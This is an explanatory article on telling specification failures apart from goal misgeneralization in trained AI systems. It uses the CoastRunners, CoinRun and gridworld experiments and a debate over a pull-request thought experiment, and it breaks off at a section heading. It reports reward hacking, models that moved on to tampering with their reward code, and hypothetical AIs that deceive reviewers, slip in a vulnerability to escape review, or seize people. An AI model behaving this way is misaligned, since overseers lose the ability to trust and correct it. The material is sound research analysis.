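# Rewarded or wrongly generalized? Telling specification failures from goal misgeneralization in trained AI models

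## The two kinds of failure and the evidence that separates them

Specification failure and goal misgeneralization are two explanations for why an AI model, after training, does something its developers did not want. In a specification failure, the developers' scoring or instructions favored the behavior, and the model learned it. In goal misgeneralization, the scoring was correct and the model still learned a wrong goal, which earned the same rewards during training but leads to different behavior in new situations. The misbehavior can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the training to tell them apart.

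### How language models learn

Most of the practical interest in the question concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed a neural network a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when he entered "The president of the united states in 2006 was" into the base version of Llama 3.1, it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with other politicians, a gambling law and calendar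 trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Where later training gives no guidance, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, and researchers call this fallback behavior the pretraining prior.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-word training on a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples of questions followed by good answers. The model then starts to respond like an assistant.

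The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. To use human judgment at scale, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer by giving each one a single-number score. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly. Lambert calls this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

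The score applies to a whole response and doesn't show why the response earned it. A model may get the same high score for being helpful, being long, or agreeing with the user. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why too much optimization against it does damage.

### Two failures, and a third thing that is neither

The specification is everything developers use to define the behavior they want from training: the reward function, the graders, the instructions to human raters and the chosen data. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term about as broadly in *Specification gaming*, and include the training environment. A specification failure is unwanted behavior that the specification favored. When a model exploits a flaw in the specification, researchers also call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

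A standard example of a specification failure comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 percent above that of human players and higher than it could have reached by completing the course normally. Nothing went wrong in the learning, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger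 algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

Language models exploit flawed tasks too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks on which a model can score well by taking unintended actions. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the eight settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. However, these results cover only behavior on test tasks, so they don't show whether a given model's training had rewarded the same exploit or the model had generalized to it from a related habit.

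The usual reference for goal misgeneralization is *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022). In one of its experiments, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at first. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent gained reward for its own correct visits and lost reward for wrong ones, but got none for following the partner. After training, the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved randomly, even though it could observe its own reward falling.

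In a different test the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues don't count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent lacked the ability to do the task. They use the term only if the model could do the intended task in the new setting but its behavior fits some other goal instead of the intended one. "Could" means that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would produce the intended performance. "Goal" means only a task that the behavior solves well, so the definition does not require the model to have desires or a goal stored somewhere in its network.

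Correct feedback can still leave open which goal a model learns. Shah and colleagues show this with an assistant that learns the flight preferences of a customer, Alice, from two past bookings. It looks for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that make the flights she chose score highest. In the first booking, Alice took a nonstop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, which give the three flights totals of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 give 9, 1 and 3, so they predict the same choice, and they also predict the second booking. An assistant that learns this second set will seek out expensive night flights. Both bookings reflected Alice's true preferences, but she picked the only nonstop flight each time, so a dislike of stops was enough to explain her choices.

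*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) lists two preconditions for goal misgeneralization, which its best-known experiment demonstrates in the platform game CoinRun. Training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, so much depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

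Some researchers call specification failure "outer misalignment" and goal misgeneralization "inner misalignment", though usage varies. Researchers also disagree about which failures belong in which category, particularly when the training situations are part of what the developers specified.

### Notation and three checks

Let R be the reward used in training and R\* the reward the developers intended. Let D be the training distribution, meaning the situations that came up in training and how often each occurred. Let b be the unwanted behavior, and let a be a better alternative in the same situation. A distinguishing situation is one in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different behavior.

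In a specification failure, the training reward R scores an unwanted behavior b above the intended behavior a somewhere in the training data D, even though the reward the designers intended, R\*, scores a above b. In goal misgeneralization, R and R\* agree on D, and the model does b in situations that were absent or rare in D. This difference suggests three checks for telling the two failures apart.

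A reward audit uses the grader from training to score matched outputs with and without the unwanted behavior b. The audit is trivial for CoastRunners, where circling scores higher than racing. Auditing a reward model takes more care. The audit has to use situations from the training distribution D, because a high score for b in a situation that never came up in training cannot have shaped the model. Reward models can also generalize badly, as Krakovna and colleagues note. If a reward model overrates b on outputs that the trained model produced during training, the trained model's failure is a specification failure, even though the reward model's error was one of generalization.

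A distribution check means searching the training distribution D for situations where the intended goal and the learned goal call for different behavior, and counting them. In a specification failure, D contains such situations, and the reward function R rewards the wrong behavior in them. In goal misgeneralization, they are missing or scarce.

Counterfactual retraining means training the model again with one element changed, either correcting the reward R and keeping the training distribution D, or widening D and keeping R. Shah and colleagues widened D in a grid game where the reward was +1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. Shields destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, learned to favor shields. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone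 and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes with the same rewards behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Since the rewards never changed, the difference must come from the training situations.

The same experiment shows that the result of a distribution check can be a matter of degree. The 25-step agents had earned reward for eating some apples but never for a shield, so D did contain information that separated the two goals. The agents learned something between those goals.

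| Check | Specification failure | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Reward audit on D | R(b) > R(a) | R(a) > R(b), or a and b never came apart |
| Distribution check | Distinguishing situations present, and R favored b in them | Distinguishing situations absent or rare |
| Retrain: correct R, keep D | b fades | b remains |
| Retrain: keep R, widen D | b remains | b fades |

The last row gives the least clear evidence. If R is wrong in only one part of D, adding situations where R is right can make b rarer overall without making it rarer in that part, so the comparison has to use the same situations before and after the addition.

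Retraining gives the strongest evidence of the three because researchers change a cause and observe the effect, but it takes so much compute that they usually repeat only the later stages. According to Lambert's figures, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to pretrain the model underneath its R1 system and 147,000 for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly a twentieth as much. Single experiments on large-scale reinforcement learning can still take 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours.

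### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants its model to name a source when one exists and to admit it when none does. The numbers in this example are invented. On questions with no published source, the model either admits this (a) or makes up a reference (b). The grader is a program that checks whether a reference is present and correctly formatted, without looking it up. It gives R(a) = 0.6 and R(b) = 0.9. The developers would have wanted R\*(a) = 0.6 and R\*(b) = 0. When reinforcement learning begins, the model makes up a reference in 1 answer out of 100.

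The average score at that point is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.603. Under the intended reward it would be 0.594, and nobody watching averages would notice a gap of 0.009. But reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score higher than the rest. In a simplified model, each round multiplies the odds of b against a by e raised to the power R(b) − R(a), here e^0.3, or about 1.35. From odds of 1 to 99, b reaches about 17 percent of answers after ten rounds and about 80 percent after twenty. By then the average score has risen to 0.84, while the average intended reward has fallen to 0.12.

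An auditor who drew 100 outputs at random from the start of training would expect to find only one invented reference. An auditor who instead wrote matched pairs and scored them would find the fault at once. If the company retrains with a grader that gives b zero, the odds of b shrink by almost half each round, but if it keeps the old grader and adds more questions without sources, b climbs as before.

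In a different version of the story, the grader looks up every reference and gives 0.9 for a real one, 0 for an invented one, and still 0.6 for an honest admission. But every training question has a published source, so "cite a real source" and "end every answer with a reference" earn exactly the same reward. After release, a user asks a question that has no source, and a model that learned to end every answer with a reference makes one up. An audit on D finds no error in the grader. The remedy is to add questions without sources, but a few may not be enough. If they make up 1 percent of D, a model that always invents a reference loses only 0.006 per answer on average.

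*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training methods for this problem that seek out levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward. These methods therefore usually pick distinguishing levels more often than chance would. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, they led agents to the true goal even when distinguishing levels made up 1 percent of the underlying mix. Across the games tested, they mostly succeeded at shares of distinguishing levels where ordinary random sampling produced the wrong goal.

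### What the answer changes

A developer who knows the cause of a failure knows what to repair. For a specification failure, the developer has to correct the feedback. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes one such repair, the removal of a reward signal that favored talk of goblins. Training the model on a wider range of situations with a faulty grader only gives it more chances to earn reward for the wrong behavior.

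Correcting the feedback can't fix goal misgeneralization, because the feedback was already right. The obvious remedy is more varied training, but developers must guess in advance which variety will matter. Shah and colleagues (2022) suggest two others. A system could keep every goal that fits its training and defer to people when those goals conflict, though it might become too cautious to be useful. Or researchers could learn enough about how networks generalize to design training that tends to produce the intended goal.

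Some cases need both kinds of repair. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) attribute specification failures to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, but warn that flawed training inputs and flawed reasoning inside the model may be hard to separate. They cite an experiment in which models rewarded for minor exploits, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. The specification was wrong to reward flattery, and the models then generalized from flattery to tampering.

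## The pull-request thought experiment: three definitions, different verdicts

"Outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" are the older labels for specification failure and goal misgeneralization. Even people who use them every day disagree about how to apply them when they know exactly what happened in a case. In early 2023 Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed this with two stories about an AI that writes pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that takes effect only when someone approves it, or "merges" it.

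In Scenario 1, developers train the AI to write pull requests from conversations in which people explain what they need. Human programmers check each pull request. If it is useful, they merge it and the AI receives a reward. They judge correctly every time during training. After release, the AI builds farms where it holds people captive and forces them to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements, which only display text.

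In Scenario 2, the training is the same and the programmers still make no mistakes. But the AI noticed that it was in training. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful.

Shah had put both scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost all called Scenario 2 inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent because Scenario 2 is Scenario 1 with more information, and more information can resolve an ambiguity but can't reverse a correct, definite answer. Anyone who is sure that Scenario 2 is inner misalignment should have called Scenario 1 either inner or ambiguous.

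Shah guesses that people respond to how a story is told. They may blame the training in Scenario 1 because it describes only the training, and the model in Scenario 2 because it describes what the model was thinking. The way a story is told can't be used to sort failures, because nearly every serious failure involves both a training process that produced a bad model and a bad model that then acted. Some researchers may also treat deliberate deception as the mark of inner misalignment, but Shah expects deception in the vast majority of catastrophic cases.

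It is possible to give the majority's answers consistently. One reader told Shah that, knowing only Scenario 1, he found it ambiguous but much more likely to be outer, because he thought the hidden plot of Scenario 2 improbable. Shah doubted that more than one person in his survey had reasoned this way. He also reported that the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, and he was much less confident that they would be confused if they had time to think. A dozen quick answers are weak evidence about a whole field, but the inconsistency is logical and doesn't depend on how many people make it.

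### Three ways to classify a failure

Shah considered three ways to make the labels precise. Each can give consistent answers to the quiz, but only after someone makes a choice that the facts of the case don't determine.

The objective-based definition compares the goal the designers intended, the goal they built into the training, and the goal that best describes what the finished system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the first and second goals, and inner misalignment is a gap between the second and third.

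It is hard to say what reward R the designers built. It could be "how useful the pull request is, as a programmer judges it". The useless print statements fail that standard, so the AI has departed from its training goal and the failure is inner. But R could also be "how likely a programmer is to merge the pull request". The farms do extremely well by that standard, so the training goal was wrong and the failure is outer. The two readings agree on every pull request in the training distribution D and differ only on the farms. Choosing between them means deciding what reward the programmers would have given in a situation that never came up in training, and whether captives' clicks count.

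Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, starts from a simple version of this test, which scores the AI's behavior in the new setting with the original reward function. Competent but unwanted behavior is an outer failure if it scores high and an inner failure if it scores low. This works well when the new setting resembles the old one. It also works in a video game, where a program computes the reward and everyone agrees on what the reward would be on a new level. Ngo points out that when the settings are very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human graders, and those cases worry him most.

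The generalization-based definition avoids that problem because it depends only on what happened in training. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the model behaved badly in new situations. A reward audit and a distribution check both fit this definition because they rely only on D.

The verdicts depend on how we define good feedback. If it means feedback that rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones, both scenarios are inner failures, because the programmers only ever merged useful pull requests. If good feedback must reward only good outputs that the AI chose for good reasons, the programmers in Scenario 2 gave bad feedback every time they merged a pull request that the AI had written to deceive them. That makes Scenario 2 an outer failure, although almost every researcher in the quiz had classified it as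 inner. Scenario 1 becomes ambiguous, because the story doesn't mention the AI's reasons.

The stricter standard is also hard to apply, since a programmer reading a pull request can't see why the AI wrote it. Monitoring the AI's reasoning might help, but Shah and colleagues (2025) warn against training on the monitor's output, because the AI may learn to hide the bad behavior instead of stopping it.

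Shah sees two advantages in the generalization-based definition. First, it doesn't require anyone to imagine rewards for situations outside training, although it still requires rewards for actions the AI could have taken but didn't, such as leaving out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. Second, the label indicates the right kind of fix.

Ngo's root-cause definition is for mixed cases, where the feedback was slightly wrong and the model also generalized badly. He asks whether the misbehavior was mainly caused by incorrect rewards or by inductive biases, which are a learning method's tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. Ngo calls this a rough classification, since both factors contribute to everything a model does. To make it more precise, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehavior.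 The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect, and clearly inner if the bias toward misbehavior is so strong that changing the rewards hardly helps.

This measure can fail to identify a main cause. Suppose the programmers wrongly merged 40 of 100,000 pull requests, and the trained AI deceives its reviewers. Correcting those 40 rewards and retraining removes the deception. So does leaving the errors in and retraining with more varied tasks. The errors and the narrow training were therefore both necessary for the deception, and the measure doesn't identify either as the main cause. Shah objects to the definition on the grounds that failures often have no single root cause.

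The verdict also depends on what counts as part of the specification. Shah understood the reader who leaned toward "outer" for Scenario 1 to include the choice of training situations in the specification, along with the reward function, and to use "inner" only for failures of the learning process itself.

| Definition | Choice someone has to make | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | The reward was for usefulness | Inner | Inner |
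| Objective-based | The reward was for getting merged | Outer | Outer |
| Generalization-based | Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Generalization-based | Good feedback rewards good outputs chosen for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Root-cause | Only wrong rewards make a failure outer | Inner | Inner |
| Root-cause | Badly chosen training situations also make it outer | Probably outer | Inner |

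Only the last row matches the majority's answers.

Ngo keeps a separate category for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the physical process that produces its reward. If the reward runs on hardware that is easy to hack and the agent learns to hack it, he thinks neither label is right. The farms look much like tampering, since the AI has seized the people who hand out its rewards. Ngo allows that manipulating human supervisors could count as tampering, but he thinks it is similar enough to ordinary misbehavior to be grouped with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization.

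### Rewards that the model never received

One critic of the objective-based definition thought Shah had objected to it for the wrong reason. Developers can often find out what reward they would have given in a new situation by running the reward function, querying the reward model or asking the human raters. But the critic argued that a reward the model never received had no influence on it, so it makes no sense to classify the model's failure by that reward. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to distrust the definition.

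Suppose two companies train the same model on the same tasks with the same random numbers, and their grading programs differ in a single line. Company A's program has a bug that would give full marks to any pull request merged by a captive. No captive appears in either company's training, so the bug never takes effect and the two finished models are identical. If Company A fixed the bug and trained again, it would get the same model. Later both models build farms. Under the objective-based definition, Company A has an outer failure and Company B an inner one, although the models and everything that shaped them are the same.

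The objection is weaker for a model that keeps learning after release. Once Company A's model has its first captives, the bug starts to produce reward, which shapes the model from then on. For such systems, Shah would choose a moment, such as when the AI begins to carry out its plan, and treat everything before it as training.

Another critic defended the distinction between outer and inner failures for training that rewards only outward behavior, which is how most reinforcement learning works. An outer failure is when the AI is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure is when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Both pull-request scenarios are then inner failures, because no one can point to a moment in training when the AI was rewarded for outward behavior the programmers didn't want. On this view, the distinction helps developers decide what to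 change. If the reward already tracks the wanted behavior exactly, replacing it with another reward for outward behavior can only make things worse, so they should change something else, such as the training environment.

The same critic thought that rewarding outward behavior alone was almost certainly a terrible plan. He considered the two labels meaningless if training also rewards or punishes what the AI is thinking. Shah replied that the labels could still be meaningful if good feedback were defined as feedback that encourages the right thing for the right reasons. Shah's own complaint was that most real failures would be a complicated mix, and that no one could say how many pieces of bad feedback it takes to make a failure outer.

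It is hard to decide how many bad rewards make a failure outer. Human raters and reward models both make mistakes, so nearly every large training run contains some bad feedback. If one bad reward is enough, almost every failure of a language model is outer. We could require that the bad rewards caused the failure, but then we would again have to identify its root cause.

### Definitions built on the best possible policy

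John Wentworth argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that most of what people call inner misalignment is really outer. His argument starts from the policy, meaning the rule by which a system chooses its actions, that earns the highest average reward R over the training distribution D:

π\* = the policy π that maximizes the expected total of R over D

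Suppose training produces a system that behaves badly. If its policy is optimal in this sense, then a bad system can earn the highest possible reward in training, and Wentworth calls that an outer failure. If its policy isn't optimal, then training missed a policy that earns more reward, and the failure comes from imperfect optimization. A true inner failure can occur only in the second case.

Wentworth's examples come from evolution, with reproductive success as the reward and the ancestral environment as the training distribution. Wanting birth control did not reduce our ancestors' reproduction, because they had no access to it. It reduces reproduction today because the environment changed, so he calls it an outer failure. He calls masturbation an inner failure because it was possible in the ancestral environment too and presumably wasted some effort, so a better-optimized human would not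 have done it.

By this reasoning, both pull-request scenarios are outer failures. If the AI wrote its pull requests as well as anyone could, it earned the maximum reward, and no other policy could have scored higher in training. This is true even in Scenario 2, despite the secret plot. Wentworth concludes that with perfect optimization, deception of this kind is always an outer failure.

A commenter objected that developers can never train a system on every situation it will meet, so Wentworth's definition makes practically every failure after release an outer one. It would also classify CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, as an outer failure. In an update, Wentworth attributed much of the dispute to vocabulary. He had counted the mismatch between training and later use as "outer", while his critics counted failures to generalize as "inner" almost by definition. He thought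 their division was reasonable but the names were misleading. He restated his substantive claim in new terms, saying that a good objective, full optimization and no failure to generalize together guarantee good behavior, whether or not the trained system runs an internal search.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms inner and outer alignment, later gave his own definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. Infinite data includes every input the model will ever receive, even after release, so generalization plays no part in this definition. Inner alignment applies only to models that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. If a model without such a search learns the wrong goal, Hubinger calls this a failure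 of objective robustness. A model can also have the right goal and pursue it badly in new situations, so in his scheme outer and inner alignment together don't guarantee good behavior.

Hubinger concludes, contrary to Wentworth, that deception is never an outer failure. A deceptive model must betray its developers on some input. Infinite data would include that input, so a model that fails on it is not optimal.

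The pull-request AI is a problem for this argument, because whether building the farms counts as a failure depends on what the reward is in that situation. If the reward is for useful code, the AI fails once the farms are running, and Hubinger's reasoning holds. If the reward is for merged pull requests, the AI is performing optimally while doing something monstrous. Hubinger's own example of a plain outer failure, an AI trained to maximize the number of paperclips, has the same structure. So his definition requires the same choice as the objective-based one. He concedes part of this, saying that the original reward may not be well defined over the whole world and that outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept" where it isn't.

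Another problem with the idea of infinite data came up in the discussion under Wentworth's essay. A system can fail to generalize even if it saw every possible input in training. For example, a medical scan doesn't always hold enough information to settle a diagnosis, so with unlimited data, a system that predicts cancer from scans would see the same image both with and without cancer. The best prediction then depends on how often each occurs, and those frequencies can differ between the training data and the hospital.

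### Dropping the labels, or keeping them and allowing mixtures

Shah's advice was to stop sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner. He counts the CoastRunners boat as a clear case of specification gaming and CoinRun as a clear case of goal misgeneralization. For the many less clear cases, he would ask about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and which facts the model knows that its overseers don't. He still thought the distinction could help people structure a plan for building a safe system. Developers would decide what good feedback means, build a process that delivers it, then look for new situations where the AI would act badly and deal with those. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes an essay in which Alex Turner rejects even that use. He criticizes the plan to capture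 what people want in a training objective, train on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

Most of the literature has kept both categories anyway, usually under the newer names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as two ways a model can become misaligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that both can occur in the same system and that either is enough to cause catastrophe. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, acknowledges that the line between goal misgeneralization and reward hacking can be vague. A model's odd habit may look like a wrong generalization until someone notices that the people rating its answers had an incentive to score that habit highly.

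In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues keep both categories but allow a single failure to come from both. For four of their five imagined failures, they list a possible fault in the training inputs alongside a possible fault in the model's thinking. In one, an AI that trades stocks is rewarded for making money and penalized when someone catches it trading on inside information, so training rewards fraud that nobody notices. The AI may also have learned to keep track of whether it is likely to be caught, and that habit could carry over to other kinds of oversight.

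The plan also returns to the pull-request example, but now the AI's reward depends on how many of its pull requests go into use, and the human reviewers are fallible. The AI writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and takes shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and supervise it less. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it put code into use without review, and floods the system with low-quality work.

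Because the reviewers now make mistakes, the generalization-based definition no longer classifies the case clearly. Training rewarded some flawed code, which is a specification failure. It never rewarded sabotaging the review process, so the AI must have generalized to that from the goal it learned. The paper describes writing good code and getting code into use as two goals that both fit the training information. But if reviewers approved code with hidden defects, the two goals had already diverged in training, and the reward had favored getting code into use. How far this shaped the AI's later behavior would depend on how often it happened, which the example doesn't specify.

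Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a capable AI that pursues a long-term goal its developers don't share, knows they don't share it, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They think this, too, would take both kinds of failure, plus better planning ability. Flawed rewards would reinforce habits such as seeking influence and hiding bad behavior, and the model's inductive biases would determine which of the goals that fit its training it carries into new situations. They consider better planning ability very likely to come and flawed rewards very common. They are least sure whether models will misgeneralize toward harmful long-term goals, with estimates ranging from very unlikely to plausible. When they wrote, they knew of examples of goal misgeneralization but none that had produced a long-term goal.

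## CoinRun: the reward is known and the goal is still wrong

The pull-request stories are hard to classify partly because nobody can say exactly what the reward was. CoinRun, a simple platform game, avoids this problem because its reward is a fixed rule in a computer program. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns a reward, and the level ends when the character takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

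Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin at random reachable spots in new levels, the agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Agents from ten training runs with different random starting points behaved this way.

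An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin is in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent, so the agent's result is weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. Its small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. The agents in the original experiment missed the coin slightly less often than an invisible-coin baseline predicted, so they may have responded to it a little.

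### Telling lost skills from a wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new setting because its skills no longer work there. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it missed the coin and reached the end. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with moved coins. In a talk, they illustrated capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast.

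They also proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes:

p_agent(path) = sum over goals g of P(path, if the agent pursues g) × P(g)

p_device(path) = sum over rules d of P(path, if the agent follows d) × P(d)

A "device" is a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the formula for goal-directed agents than under the formula for devices. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that headed straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route.

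The researchers generated those paths by rule and did not run the calculation on CoinRun agents. They acknowledge that choosing sensible prior probabilities for goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. CoinRun offers simpler evidence of competence, since the agent keeps crossing difficult levels without dying.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

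The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward the current situation will lead to. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training, so the mistake could have started in either.

To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates at different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or middle, and the coin made no significant difference. To test the actor, they changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

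The critic had therefore learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to go for the coin. The two proxies lead to the same behavior as long as the wall is solid, so only a level that no designer would normally build could distinguish them. The result also undermines the assumption that a trained system has a single goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

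### Retraining with moved coins

To find out whether the training levels had caused the failure, Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the same reward but placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, up to about 20 percent. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Randomizing the coin in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. The paper gives the exact rates only in a plot, but one reader of an early version reported a roughly threefold drop at 2 percent. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more training levels had randomly placed coins, so part of the drop may come from agents that never got far enough to run past a coin.

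This experiment is a good model for counterfactual retraining because it changed the levels but kept the same reward rule, network and learning algorithm. If the reward had favored reaching the end over taking the coin, the agents would have learned to go to the end in the added levels too. Instead they learned to go for the coin. The reward was therefore correct, but the original levels did not make clear that it was for taking the coin. The generalization-based definition leads to the same conclusion, since agents in the original training were rewarded only when they took the coin.

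The retraining also shows that a network of this kind can learn to find a coin anywhere. It does not quite prove that the original agent had that ability in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the retrained agents started from scratch. The original agent could probably have learned quickly, given its skill at crossing levels, but a direct test would have given that agent a small amount of extra training.

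Surprisingly, 2 percent was enough to change what the agents learned. An agent that always runs right would lose very little reward on those levels. If it picks up the coin by accident in 59 percent of them, it misses the coin in only about 0.8 percent of all levels, and its average reward falls by 0.08 out of 10.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position more gently, placing it 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along each training level. Their agents learned to get the coin wherever it was. But the amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues built, a mouse trained on cheese in or near the top right corner still relied on the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

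### The monster gridworld and how much staging it took

In the gridworld with apples, monsters and shields, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, while agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes then collected them at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. The grid was 14 by 14 squares and began with five of each object, and an agent could hold up to ten shields. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents at each episode length for at least 3 billion steps, discarded the best and worst of each ten, and tested the rest on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

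In this experiment, the agent created the new situation itself by destroying the monsters, without anyone moving an object or changing a rule. It rarely managed this within 25 steps. A wrong goal can therefore appear just because a system runs for longer or gets better at its task. Shah and colleagues built a separate game in which an agent earned reward for chopping trees, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

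The examples took varying amounts of adjustment. One of the researchers later recalled, warning that some details might be wrong, that the monster game needed quite a lot. The first agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other agents did not learn to plan a path. The tree game began as a version of the monster game with continuous learning, but the agents usually failed to learn it, and the researchers eventually removed the shields.

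Another example worked immediately. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked for the value of 6 before answering. Other ideas failed. For example, the researchers suspected that a model used to summarizing news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but too erratically to look like it was competently pursuing a goal.

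Shah and colleagues conclude that their designed examples reveal little about how often goal misgeneralization occurs in practice. How much they adjusted the examples matters less for identifying the cause, because once the monster game worked, comparing episode lengths was still a fair test of why the agents collected shields.

### How rare distinguishing levels can be

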